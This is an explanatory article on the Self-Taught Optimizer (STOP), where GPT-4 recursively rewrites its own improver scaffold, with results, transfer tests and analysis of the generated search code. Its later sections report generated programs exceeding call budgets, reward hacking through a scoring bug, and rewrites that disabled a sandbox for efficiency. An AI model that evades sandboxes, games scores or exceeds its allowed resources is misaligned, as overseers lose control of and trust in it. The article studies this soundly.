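# Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP): a program that uses a language model to improve its own code

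## What STOP is and how it improves its own code

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) is a method in which a short program uses a language model to rewrite other programs, then applies the same procedure to its own source code. A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, generates text, including code, in response to a text prompt. The model itself does not change during this process.

Eric Zelikman, Eliana Lorch, Lester Mackey and Adam Tauman Kalai developed STOP, largely at Microsoft Research. They first described it in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, a preprint they posted to arXiv in October 2023. They presented it as a poster at an optimization workshop at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. The final version appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2024, and the code is public.

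### Scaffolds and self-improving programs

Language models often do better on hard problems when ordinary program code, known as a scaffold, organises several calls to them. Tree of Thoughts, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2023, is a typical example. Given a puzzle, it prompts the model for several possible next steps, prompts it again to judge them, drops the poor ones and continues from the rest, so the search branches like a tree. A fixed program controls when to call the model and which answers to keep.

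People designed Tree of Thoughts and most other scaffolds of that period by hand. Promptbreeder, a 2023 system, had already automated part of this work by using a language model to improve the prompts inside a given scaffold, but it does not change the scaffold's structure. Zelikman and colleagues observed that choosing a scaffold is itself an optimization problem. A scaffold that improves programs can therefore take a scaffold as its input, including itself.

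The idea of a program that improves itself dates from the 1960s. The statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1966 that programs with a real capacity for self-improvement would start "a rapid evolutionary process". This is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system's improvements to itself make it better at improving itself further. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the idea with the Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement.

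STOP does not require proof that a change will help. It tries out changes, measures how well the changed programs perform and keeps the one with the best score, so a change can turn out to be a mistake. It does not alter the language model itself, which is why Zelikman and colleagues call the work "not full recursive self-improvement".

### Tasks, improvers and the update rule

A *solution* s is a piece of text, in practice the source code of a program. A *utility* u is a function that runs a solution and gives it a score. Together they define a task (u, s), which is to find a program that scores higher than s under u. Zelikman and colleagues call the problems an improver is supposed to help with *downstream tasks*. In their main experiment, the downstream task was learning parity with noise, in which a program must infer a hidden subset of bits from examples, some of which are mislabelled.

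An *improver* I is a program that takes a utility, a solution and a language model L, and returns a new solution s′:

s′ = I(u, s, L), ideally with u(s′) much higher than u(s).

To compare improvers one needs a score for them too. This is the *meta-utility*, written û. Given a collection D of downstream tasks,

û(I) = the average of u(I(u, s, L)) over all tasks (u, s) in D.

STOP measures how good an improver is by running it on each task, scoring the programs it returns, and averaging the scores.

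An improver is itself a piece of source code, and the meta-utility is a function that scores pieces of source code of exactly this kind. The pair (û, I) is therefore a task like any other, and I can work on it. STOP starts from a simple human-written program, the *seed improver* I₀, and repeats one line:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The improver Iₜ₋₁ appears twice on the right-hand side because it is both the program being run and the text that program works on. The experimenter fixes the number of rounds, T, in advance according to the computing budget, and the loop outputs I_T.

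### One round, step by step

In the first round of the loop, the seed improver takes its own source code as the solution and the meta-utility as the utility. It inserts both into a prompt and requests a batch of rewrites from GPT-4. Each reply should contain a complete new improver.

The seed improver then scores the candidates with the meta-utility. To score one candidate, the meta-utility executes the candidate's code and gives it the downstream task, which consists of an initial program for the parity problem, the function that scores such programs, and a limit on GPT-4 calls. The candidate then acts as an improver itself, sending its own prompts to GPT-4, searching as its code specifies, and returning a parity program. The downstream utility runs that program and measures its accuracy. Because GPT-4's replies vary between calls, the meta-utility runs this trial on five identical copies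 of the task and averages the results. A candidate whose code fails to load receives a score of zero.

When every candidate has a score, the seed improver returns the highest-scoring one, which becomes I₁.

In the second round, I₁ searches for improvements to its own source code. If GPT-4 wrote I₁ to keep several good solutions and refine each of them, I₁ will do the same with versions of its own code. The method is recursive because the improver produced in one round runs the search in the next. Running the seed improver in every round on a growing program would also optimize it repeatedly, but the search procedure would never change.

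This loop does not guarantee progress. The seed improver returns the best of the new candidates without comparing it with the program it started from, so if every rewrite is worse than the original, the least bad one still replaces it. Another problem is that the meta-utility measures how well an improver improves a parity program, whereas in the next round it has to improve an improver, which is a longer and rather different piece of code. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that they are relying on the intuition that a scaffold that is good at improving downstream solutions is more likely to be a good scaffold in general, and so more likely to be good at improving itself.

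### Why the seed improver is so simple

Stripped of its Python details, the seed improver does the following:

```
improve(solution, utility, model):
    prompt     = instructions + solution + description of utility
    candidates = code from one batch of replies to prompt
    return the candidate with the highest utility
```

The instructions give the model the role of an expert in optimizing algorithms and call for creativity. The model must propose an idea before implementing it, and its main improvement must be new and non-trivial. The procedure does not make a second attempt at a promising candidate or keep a record of what failed.

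Zelikman and colleagues wanted a seed improver that would achieve something on an ordinary task while leaving GPT-4 as much freedom as possible. They also wanted its prompt to be short, partly because longer prompts cost more and partly because self-improvement nests code inside text inside code. When the seed improver works on itself, its prompt contains its own source code, which includes the prompt template. Every extra instruction in the template therefore appears twice, once as an instruction and once as part of the code to be improved.

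The seed improver is simple, but it was tuned somewhat. The team tried several variants of the prompt and heuristically chose the one that led GPT-4 to produce the most novel improvers. An earlier seed didn't indicate that the model could send prompts in batches. This mattered because GPT-4 was slow and searches without batching took too long.

A simple seed is also easy to improve on. In one version of the budget, an improver may call the language model five times per task and draw five samples, or replies, each time. The seed improver makes only one call, so it uses five of its 25 permitted samples. A rewritten improver can do better just by using the remaining samples, even without a smarter search method. It can also produce longer programs by making several calls and assembling the parts, whereas the seed takes each new program from a single reply and so can't exceed the model's maximum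 output length.

### What the prompts contain

STOP passes each utility to an improver in two forms. One is a callable function, which the improver uses to score candidates. The other is a description, a string containing the essential parts of the function's source code. This string goes into the prompt so that GPT-4 can write code to meet the scoring criteria, which the function's numerical output doesn't include.

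The description also includes limits on how long a program may run and how often it may call the scoring function or the model. Zelikman and colleagues first put these limits in the seed improver's own prompt, but that prompt is part of the code being revised, and later versions of the improver dropped the limits. Moving them to the description kept the improver from removing them, but it also separated them from the code that has to respect them, and the model may be less likely to take them into account. The team also tried describing the utility in plain English instead of code and found that non-trivial improvements became rarer.

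The description can be a simplified version of the real function. The team left out logging code and random seeds, and showed the model a simpler timeout mechanism than the one they ran.

When an improver is run on its own code, the prompt to GPT-4 deliberately omits the downstream task. The prompt contains the improver's source, where the task and the solution appear only as placeholders, and a description of the meta-utility, which shows that the score is an average over some downstream utility but not which one. GPT-4 receives the full parity problem only later, when a candidate improver works on it during scoring. It therefore cannot build parity-specific tricks into an improver except by chance. Zelikman and colleagues rely on this to make it plausible that an improver tuned on one task would help on others.

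The protection is incomplete because the choice among candidates still depends on their parity scores. If a search strategy suits parity programs and little else, the loop will favour it even though no prompt mentions parity.

### What a round costs

Scoring an improver is expensive because every score requires many further calls to the language model. The cost of a round grows roughly as

(budget for u + budget for L) × budget for û,

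where each budget is the number of times that an improver may use the function in question. The paper contains two worked settings of these budgets. One comes from a separate test of whether GPT-4 would disable a safety restriction, in which the team generated improvers but did not run them. The other comes from the general description of the meta-utility. The totals in the last row follow by multiplication.

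| | Safety-restriction test | General description |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the meta-utility | 25 | 37 |
| Copies of the downstream task | 5 | 5 |
| Language-model calls per copy | 5 | 6 |
| Samples per call | 5 | 6 |
| Maximum samples for scoring | 3,125 | 6,660 |

Zelikman and colleagues report that the parity experiment took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round in each run. This roughly matches 3,125, but they treat the budgets as adjustable settings, and the figures match only if a "call" means one sample, since 25 × 5 × 5 requests would come to just 625. The totals are also upper limits. A seed improver that draws five candidates and scores each once can trigger at most 5 × 5 × 25 = 625 samples of scoring in the first round. Later improvers search more and can come much closer to the limit.

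Using a finished improver takes far less computation than producing it. Under the smaller setting, it may draw at most 25 samples per task, while each round of the search that produced it takes thousands. Zelikman and colleagues therefore describe STOP as a "pre-optimization" step, comparable to the initial training of a language model, because a large amount of computation is done once and benefits many later tasks. Whether the benefit justifies that computation depends on how well the improver works on tasks outside the search.

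### A guarantee that needs a million tasks

An appendix to the paper addresses that question mathematically. Suppose that downstream tasks come from some probability distribution. What one would really like to maximize is ū(I), the expected score of an improver on a fresh task from that distribution. The meta-utility û(I) is only an average over the n tasks at hand, and an improver might do well on those by luck. Zelikman and colleagues prove that if the n tasks are independent draws and all scores lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the two quantities differ by less than

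ε = √[(l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n]

for every improver of at most l characters at once, where |Σ| is the number of different characters available. Whoever picks the improver with the highest û then ends up within 2ε of the best achievable ū.

The argument is a standard one. For any single improver, the chance that its average over n tasks strays far from its true mean shrinks exponentially with n. There are fewer than |Σ|^(l+1) programs of the permitted length, and adding up the small chances over all of them still leaves a total below δ, provided that n is large enough. (The printed proof has a fraction upside down in the middle step, but the result holds once one turns it over.)

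The difficulty is how large n must be. With l = 2,000 characters (about twice the length of the seed improver), an alphabet of 100 characters and δ = 0.05, l ln|Σ| is about 9,210 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. For ε = 0.1, a margin of ten percentage points, n must be 9,213 / 0.01, or about 920,000 independent tasks. A more careful version of the same proof would only halve this number, to about 460,000.

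STOP used five copies of one task. With n = 5, the formula gives ε ≈ 43 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1, so the bound excludes nothing. The copies average out the randomness in GPT-4's replies, but they are not independent draws from a wider range of problems, so they don't show how an improver would do on a different kind of problem. The theorem shows that optimizing û is a sensible aim in principle when tasks are plentiful, but any confidence that STOP's improvers generalize has to come from trying them on new tasks.

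### Scoring the improvement of improvers

The same appendix discusses the gap between improving downstream programs and improving improvers. Scoring improvers directly on how well they improve other improvers would be a circular way to close this gap, because judging an improver would require judging the improvers it produces, which would in turn require judging the improvers they produce.

Zelikman and colleagues break the circle with a coin flip. They switch to a slightly different kind of program, a *maximizer* M, which takes a utility and returns a solution without needing an initial one. The two forms are interchangeable in theory, and STOP uses improvers because a starting solution helped in practice. Let ũ(M) be the average score of M's solutions on downstream tasks, and let the coin come up heads with probability λ. Call the new recursive score r. Then

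- on heads, r(M) = ũ(M), so M goes straight to the downstream tasks;
- on tails, r(M) = r(M(r)), so M first produces a new maximizer, with r itself as the target, and the coin decides again what happens to the new one.

With λ = 1/2, half of the weight falls on M's own downstream performance, a quarter on that of the maximizer M produces, an eighth on that of the next maximizer, and so on. The coin eventually comes up heads, so the chain ends at a downstream task and the score is well defined. On average the chain contains 1/λ maximizer calls. The smaller λ is, the more weight falls on the ability to produce good successors over several generations, and the less on immediate results.

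This is arguably the right objective for a self-improving program, but it takes a lot of computation, because a maximizer that searches for a high r must evaluate r repeatedly, and each evaluation may start another search. It also doesn't guarantee quality. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a program that returns an exact copy of itself when given r as its target, which seems a natural end point for the process, could just as well be a minimizer, because only the seed pushes the process towards high scores.

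The experiments scored every improver by û, which measures only downstream results, and did not use r. Skill at self-improvement could therefore be seen only indirectly, in whether an improver produced a better one in the next round.

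## How well the improved programs performed

### The parity task

The main experiment tested STOP on a single downstream task, learning parity with noise (LPN). A parity function counts the 1s in a hidden subset of the positions in a string of bits, and returns 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. For example, if the hidden subset is the first and third positions, the string 1010 gets the label 0 because it has two 1s there, and 1100 gets the label 1 because it has one. A learner sees strings with their labels but not the subset, and has to predict the labels of new strings.

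If every label is correct, simple algebra solves the problem. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not, and likewise for s₂, s₃ and s₄. Each example then gives an equation in which only odd and even matter, so that 1 + 1 = 0:

| String | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 0 | s₁ + s₃ = 0 |
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0111 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 |
| 0101 | 0 | s₂ + s₄ = 0 |

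Subtracting the last equation from the third gives s₃ = 1. It follows that s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0 and s₄ = 0, which is the right subset.

Now suppose the last label is wrongly recorded as 1. The same steps give s₃ = 0, s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1 and s₄ = 0, so the answer is the second position alone. The equations still have a solution, and nothing about it reveals the mistake. Errors like this make the problem very hard for long strings. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reports that the best known algorithm takes time 2^O(d/log d) for strings of d bits, which is not much better than trying all 2^d subsets.

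Zelikman and colleagues used strings of only 10 bits. Each position had a 30% chance of being in the hidden subset. A program received 100 training examples, about 5% of them with wrong labels, and had two seconds to predict the labels of 20 test strings. Its score was the share of correct predictions, averaged over 20 such instances.

At this size there are only 1,024 subsets, so a program can try them all. The right subset gets about 5 of the 100 training labels wrong, while a wrong subset matches the labels only by chance and gets about 50 wrong. The probability that any wrong subset gets 15 or fewer wrong is less than one in a billion. Checking every subset takes about a million elementary steps, which fits within the time limit, so a short program can score close to 100%.

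Random guessing scores 50%. A slightly better program might check only whether the label is constant or matches a single bit. About 15% of hidden subsets contain at most one position, so this program would average about 57% even though it can't handle parity in general. An average score around 60% is therefore weak evidence that a program has solved the task.

### Results with GPT-4

The team ran STOP five times with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) and tested the improvers on 50 LPN instances not used in the search. The mean test meta-utility, here the average accuracy of the parity programs an improver produces, rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement.

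Individual runs did not always follow this pattern, because skill with parity programs may not carry over to self-improvement and GPT-4's replies vary. The paper plots the averages with standard errors but does not give the final score as a number.

Among the alternatives, the seed improver reached about 61%. A chain-of-thought baseline, in which GPT-4 reasons step by step before answering, reached 57.7%, or 49.6% when attempts that ended in an error are included. A greedy iterative baseline, which starts each batch of rewrites from the best one in the previous batch, reached 64.2%.

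All of these results are far below what an exhaustive search over the 1,024 subsets would achieve, partly because GPT-4 sometimes wrote programs that were too slow. One program trained a neural network for a thousand rounds and ran out of time.

The experiment shows that GPT-4 could improve on a deliberately simple starting point. Neither baseline represents the best scaffolds that people had built by hand, and Zelikman and colleagues did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those of human experts.

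### Results with weaker models

Self-improvement usually failed with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model. Only three of 25 runs (12%) gained at least 3%, and mean performance fell. The seed improver scored slightly higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), so a lower starting score doesn't explain the failures. GPT-4 started lower mainly because it more often wrote complicated programs that timed out.

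GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some of its improvers made random replacements in a program's lines. A short parity program often still worked after these changes, but an improver is longer and more likely to break. An improver using this strategy could therefore score well on parity and then damage its own code in the next round.

Another failure stopped progress altogether. Suppose most of the candidates in a round make parity programs worse, and one has a bug that makes it return its input unchanged. That candidate does no harm, so it can get the highest score and become the next improver. When it is then given its own source code to improve, it returns that unchanged too, and the same happens in every later round.

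The team also tried Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. It was poor at improving parity programs, but its performance declined more gradually than GPT-3.5's. Its edits were mostly small and harmless, such as rewording the prompt, improving the documentation or storing scores to avoid computing them twice.

Zelikman and colleagues concluded that STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any open model of the time. More recent work suggests that smaller models can now improve their own scaffolds somewhat, though a different model can improve them more. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), Gemma-4-31B raised its own success rate on a set of software security tasks by 6.5 percentage points when it rewrote its scaffold, and by 26.7 points when another model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, did the rewriting.

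STOP's comparison between the seed improver and its successors is better designed than most in this field. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claim to produce a better improver, only four, including STOP, compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. Only 22% of the 90 studies evaluate two or more repeats of the whole self-improvement loop.

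Chen and colleagues list STOP's result as "mixed", presumably because performance rose with GPT-4 and fell with GPT-3.5. It is the only one of the 23 studies with such a comparison whose result does not simply favour the new method.

### Transfer to other tasks

To see whether an improver would help beyond parity, the team tested one on five other tasks without optimizing it further. They chose one of the better-performing improvers from the GPT-4 runs, one that STOP had produced after four rounds.

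- *String grid distance* gives the program a string of As and Bs and a target number. It must find a second string whose distance from the first, under a particular formula, equals the target.
- *Modified quadratic assignment* asks it to assign 15 facilities to 15 locations, taking into account the traffic between facilities and each facility's preferences.
- *3-SAT* asks for true or false values for 50 variables that satisfy 200 conditions at once.
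- *Maxcut* asks it to split a network of 300 nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have as much total weight as possible.
- *Parity without noise* is the original task with correct labels and 80 training examples.

| Task | Starting program | After seed improver | After improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
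| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (score, not a percentage) | 0 | 587.2 | 742.7 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved improver did better than the seed improver on every task, but the gains ranged from 1.5 percentage points on quadratic assignment to 54 on 3-SAT.

Each task's scoring rules affect these numbers. In 3-SAT, a program has 10 milliseconds per formula, and a single timeout reduces its score on all 100 formulas to zero. Much of the gain could therefore come from finding a program that reliably finishes in time. In string grid distance, a program gets up to half a point for a near miss. The starting program returns the given string unchanged and already scores 43.9%, so the seed improver made almost no progress there.

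The results for two tasks, quadratic assignment and maxcut, are harder to interpret. The paper describes quadratic assignment as a problem of minimizing costs, but the published scoring code rewards higher costs and adds a program's running time to its score. For maxcut, a random split of the network in the published code would score about 4,900. The reported averages are much lower, so either many programs failed and scored zero or the team used different settings. The code shown to GPT-4 was simplified, which may explain some of these discrepancies.

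### More samples or better search?

Part of the gain could come simply from asking GPT-4 for more programs, because the seed improver leaves most of its budget unused. The code listings in Zelikman and colleagues show that the transferred improver requests three batches of replies, while the seed requests one. If each batch contains six replies, that is 18 samples against 6. Their budgets match only in that both improvers have the same limit.

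The rest of the transferred improver's code adds little. All three batches start from the original program, so the second and third do not build on what the first found. The code calculates new values for the temperature, the setting that controls how much GPT-4's replies vary, but the loop cannot use them and continues with 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. A step meant to keep only the best programs keeps all of them, because its limit is the size of a full batch. The remaining differences are a slightly altered prompt, the three temperatures, and three times as many programs to choose from.

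A rough calculation shows how much the extra samples might explain. Assume that each batch either finds a perfect program or makes no progress at all, and that batches succeed independently. On 3-SAT the seed's score of 21.2% then means that one batch succeeds 21.2% of the time. At least one of three batches would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.212)³ ≈ 0.51.

Tripling the samples would thus raise the score from 21% to about 51%, more than half of the way to the improved improver's 75.1%. For noiseless parity, where guessing scores 50%, the same reasoning gives about 73%, compared with an actual 81.7%. For string grid distance, it gives only about 45%, well short of the actual 56.7%.

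These estimates suggest that extra sampling could account for much of the two biggest percentage gains, but probably not all of the improvement. The estimates depend on a crude assumption, and the transfer table has no error margins.

The greedy baseline partly controls for this effect. It also makes repeated calls, and it scored only about three points more than the seed on LPN, so spending more of the budget that way did not help much. However, it refines one program at a time, whereas the transferred improver makes three fresh attempts from the same starting point. The team also ran it only on LPN, so the transfer results have no control for the number of samples. A direct test would run the seed improver three times on each task and keep the best program.

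### Limits of the experiments

Five runs are enough to show an average trend but too few to measure precisely how often self-improvement succeeds. The transfer experiment used only one improver, which the team had picked for its good performance. The tasks were new, so this was a fair test of that improver, but it does not show how well a typical improver produced by STOP would transfer.

The team also adjusted the difficulty of the tasks so that the seed could at least sometimes improve the starting program but GPT-4 would not get a perfect score immediately. This was sensible because the experiment needed room for improvement, but the size of the gains partly reflects this choice. On much easier or harder tasks, a better improver might make no difference.

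All of the tasks are small algorithmic problems that a computer can score quickly. STOP needs quick scoring because each round can involve thousands of programs. Zelikman and colleagues did not use standard coding benchmarks because the answer to a single problem is usually either right or wrong, which makes it a noisy measure of an improver. Running a whole benchmark for every candidate would have cost too much. Many kinds of programming work also have no scoring function that captures what people want.

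The results also depend on GPT-4, a closed model. Zelikman and colleagues warned that OpenAI might withdraw it, which would prevent others from repeating the experiment exactly, even with the published code. They hoped to find out whether STOP works with other models as capable as GPT-4, but no one appears to have published a replication with a newer model.

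## The programs GPT-4 wrote: search strategies and broken constraints

When asked for a better improver, GPT-4 often wrote a standard search method, adapted so that a language model produces the candidate programs. Zelikman and colleagues published more than a dozen examples. Most are proposals, which GPT-4 wrote but the loop did not necessarily select as the next improver. Seven follow the format of an earlier seed improver. The paper prints in full two improvers that the loop did select, the four-round improver from the transfer test and another from a ten-round run. The loop selected other strategies too, but the paper does not report how often it selected each one.

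### Beam search

Beam search was the most common strategy. It keeps several of the best programs found so far, requests rewrites of each, ranks the results by score and repeats. One of GPT-4's versions requests ten rewrites of the starting program at a temperature of 0.9 and keeps the best three. It then requests five rewrites of each of those at 0.4, which gives smaller variations, and returns the highest-scoring result. This takes 25 samples in total. Unlike the seed improver, it builds on its first batch of rewrites.

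The code's second-stage prompts leave out the scoring function, so GPT-4 has to refine a program without being given the criteria. The code also chooses its final result only from the second stage, so if every refinement makes things worse, it discards the best program it had. A longer version by GPT-4 avoids both problems by repeating the scoring code in every prompt and keeping a separate record of the best program so far.

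### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of programs. It combines pairs of them (crossover), makes small changes to the results (mutation) and gives high-scoring programs a better chance of surviving. GPT-4 proposed this approach very often, but many of its versions treated programs as plain strings of letters.

In one example, crossover joins the beginning of one program to the end of another at a random point. Mutation then gives every character a 5% chance of being replaced by a random lowercase letter. Even a 200-character program has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of staying unchanged, and a single wrong letter is usually enough to stop Python code from running. The algorithm also replaces the whole population with these offspring in each generation, so it loses the working programs that GPT-4 supplied at the start.

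The more sensible versions use the language model to make the changes. One still joins two programs at a random line, but then asks the model to improve the result, which gives the model a chance to fix any code the join broke. This version ranks old and new programs together and keeps the best ten. Another asks the model to do both the crossover and the mutation, which is a better idea, but the published code would crash because an inner function assigns to a variable of the outer function without declaring it `nonlocal`.

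### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing keeps one current program and sometimes replaces it with a worse one. This can help when every small change to the current program lowers the score but a larger change would raise it. The method always accepts an improvement. It accepts a worse program with probability

exp(Δu / T),

where Δu is the change in score (a negative number here) and T is a temperature that falls over time. At a high T the search wanders freely, and at a low T it accepts almost nothing but improvements. GPT-4's version uses the same number for T and for the model's sampling temperature. It starts at 1.0 and is meant to shrink by 40% each round, reaching 0.13 after four reductions.

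| Loss in score | Accepted at T = 1 | Accepted at T = 0.36 | Accepted at T = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 87% | 68% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 57% | 21% |
| 0.50 | 61% | 25% | 2% |

These temperatures are too high for scores between 0 and 1. A loss of five percentage points is substantial on the parity task, yet the rule accepts it about two-thirds of the time even at the end. With T = 0.02, it would accept such a loss only 8% of the time.

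The published code would stop while T is still 1, before T could fall to 0.13, because it sends at least five requests in parallel in the first round and uses up its own limit of five. It also considers the starting program as a candidate again after each batch of replies, and it keeps no separate record of the best program. On the parity task, the starting program scores about 50%. Even if GPT-4 had written a perfect program, the last step would swap it for the starting program with probability exp(−0.5), about 61%.

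### Improving one part at a time

A less common strategy is to split a program into its functions and ask the language model to rewrite one function at a time. Suppose a program has ten independent parts, and each attempt at a part succeeds half the time. A rewrite of the whole program gets all ten right only once in 1,024 attempts, so 40 such rewrites have about a 4% chance of producing a fully correct program. Using the 40 attempts to try each part four times raises the chance to about 52%, if the score shows when a part has improved.

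GPT-4's code does not achieve this advantage because it inserts each rewritten function into the original program, never into the improved one. If it finds better versions of two functions, it cannot combine them, so it returns the original program with at most one function changed.

A related program attaches a different hint to each request, such as to use a better data structure or less memory, and returns the highest-scoring reply. All five hints concern efficiency, although most of the test tasks are scored mainly on correctness.

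### Varying the temperature and bandit methods

Some programs changed only the sampling temperature. They started with a high temperature to get varied replies, lowered it as the budget ran out, and kept whichever candidate program scored best.

Others treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. A standard rule chooses the option with the highest value of

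average score + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the total number of tries and n is the number of tries of that option. The second term favours options that the search has rarely tried.

GPT-4 applied this rule in two ways. One program keeps the three best solutions and uses a version of the rule to decide which to improve next. However, it writes its prompt only once, with the starting program in it, so GPT-4 receives the same text whichever solution the rule chooses. The other program treats different sampling temperatures as the slot machines. It first looks up the best temperature in a list that is still empty, so it stops with an error before its first request.

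### A ten-round improver

The ten-round improver acquired these ideas gradually. The first change made it adjust the temperature according to the number of calls left. It then gained a rule for stopping early when the search was no longer finding improvements, and a variable number of requests per batch. In the seventh round it gained two modes, "exploit" at the normal temperature and "explore" at twice that temperature. In the eighth it began counting the improvements from each mode and favouring the mode that had produced more. The finished program keeps its three best solutions and returns the top one.

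Much of this code has little or no effect. As in the first bandit program, the prompt always contains the starting program, so the three stored solutions never reach GPT-4. The code also counts each sample as a call. Under a limit of five calls with five samples each, the first batch of five samples uses up the count. The program then sends two or three single requests and stops, having drawn seven or eight of the 25 samples allowed. The early-stopping rule never takes effect.

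The program also divides by the current solution's score, so it would crash on tasks whose starting program scores zero, such as 3-SAT and maxcut. The parity task does not trigger this error because its starting program scores well above zero.

Both winning improvers that the paper prints in full are therefore close to plain repeated sampling from the starting program. More recent work suggests this is often a strong method. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared elaborate systems for evolving programs with two simple baselines. One samples programs independently and keeps the best, and the other also shows the model some earlier programs that ran successfully. In each of four domains, at least one baseline matched or beat a specialised system on the same budget.

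In one of those domains, designing scaffolds for competition mathematics, Gideoni and colleagues found that every automated search chose a scaffold that did worse on the test problems than a simple majority vote over several answers. The searches had scored each scaffold on only three passes through the problems, so a scaffold could win by luck. STOP averages only five trials per candidate, so it faces a similar risk that an improver will win even if its more sophisticated features contribute nothing.

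### Smaller changes in later rounds

The seed prompt requires novel and non-trivial improvements, but Zelikman and colleagues observed that the changes tended to become smaller and less creative over successive rounds. Later versions usually kept the central idea and added refinements, such as stored scores, extra hints or a temperature schedule. The explore and exploit modes, which appeared only in the seventh round, are an exception.

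Newer systems also make many small adjustments. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four code-search systems. The most common edit was tuning a numerical setting, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines a search added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The comparison with STOP is indirect because the study covered programs for particular tasks, not programs that improve other programs.

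### Were the strategies new?

This version of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before Tree of Thoughts and most other scaffolds were published. GPT-4 nevertheless proposed a method similar to Tree of Thoughts, applying beam search to a language model's output. It also proposed a scaffold based on simulated annealing, and Zelikman and colleagues knew of no earlier one.

The underlying algorithms are decades old, however, and would have appeared many times in GPT-4's training data. The paper's appendix on novelty acknowledges this and notes that other researchers had already used simulated annealing on a language task, that outsiders do not know exactly what GPT-4's training data contained, and that one can describe almost any new search algorithm as a variant of an old one. It claims only that the automatic search for ways to apply known methods to language models, and to self-improvement,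 was new.

On this view, the difficult part is deciding how to map an old algorithm onto the new problem. The published programs suggest that GPT-4 managed this only some of the time. The textbook part of its code is often right, but the part that links it to the language model is often missing or wrong. For example, GPT-4 wrote genetic algorithms with mutation, but only a small share of them used the language model to do the mutating. It also wrote a recognisable bandit rule but did not connect the rule's choice to the prompt.

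### Ignored budgets

When the team did not strictly enforce the limits on calls, samples and scoring, most of the generated programs still stayed within them at first. Programs that exceeded the limits could search more and therefore scored higher, so the improver, which compares only scores, selected them.

At least one program tried to create a new connection to the language model with a larger budget, instead of using the connection it was given. It calculated the new budget from the scoring budget, so GPT-4 may have confused the two.

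Some overruns are ordinary bugs. GPT-4's longer beam search sets a limit of five calls, but it starts several calls in parallel before updating its count and can end up making seven. The selection process rewards the extra samples whether they come from a bug or a deliberate workaround, so code that the improver cannot rewrite has to enforce the limits.

### An accuracy above 1,000%

The team also ran into reward hacking, in which a program scores well by exploiting a flaw in the measure without doing what its designers intended. The first version of the parity score divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test strings. Some generated code returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, which produced a score above 1,000%.

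NumPy, the Python library that made the comparison, does not always report an error when two arrays have different shapes. If the predictions form a column and the correct labels form a row, NumPy compares every prediction with every label, so 20 test strings produce 400 comparisons instead of 20. If about half of them match, as they would with random guesses, dividing the 200 matches by 20 strings gives a score of about 10, or 1,000%.

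A correct program can score at most 100%, so it would lose to any program with this fault. GPT-4 did not need to notice the flaw for such a program to win, because the selection step would pick one that triggered it by accident. The published scoring code converts both arrays to the same shape before comparing them.

### The sandbox test

Zelikman and colleagues tested how often GPT-4 would remove a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage a program can do. They added a sandbox setting to the seed improver and the scoring code, then generated 10,000 independent rewrites of the seed with each model. They repeated the test with a comment in the seed's code warning against changing the setting.

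| Share of rewrites with a bypass | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.42% (95% interval 0.31–0.57%) | 0.12% (0.07–0.21%) |
| With warning | 0.46% (0.35–0.61%) | 0.17% (0.11–0.27%) |

These percentages correspond to 42 and 46 rewrites for GPT-4, and 12 and 17 for GPT-3.5. The rates are slightly higher with the warning, but chance could easily produce differences this small. The data therefore do not suggest that the warning helped, nor do they show that it made things worse. The difference between the two models is too large for chance to explain easily.

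The team searched this code for two pieces of text that would indicate an attempt to run a program outside the sandbox, but did not run any of it. Such a search can count text in code that would never execute and can miss a bypass written another way, so it doesn't measure how often a model escapes a sandbox.

The team read GPT-4's plans and found no mention of anything malicious. In its comments, GPT-4 gave efficiency or a similar reason for removing the sandbox. It once proposed testing candidate programs without the sandbox first and then retesting the best ones inside it, but any damage would already have happened by then.

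A rate below 1% can still matter in a search that generates many programs. If each candidate independently has a 0.42% chance of containing a bypass, a round with 25 candidates has about a 10% chance of including at least one. If the bypass also made a program faster or raised its score, the loop would tend to keep that program.

### The case for studying this behaviour

Zelikman and colleagues discuss whether research on self-improving programs is wise. They argue that STOP adds little immediate risk, because it leaves the language model unchanged and its scaffolds were probably no better than those of human experts. They would also rather discover problems with GPT-4 in a simple setting than with a more powerful model in real use. The bypasses they found were crude and easy to detect, which makes them convenient for testing safeguards.

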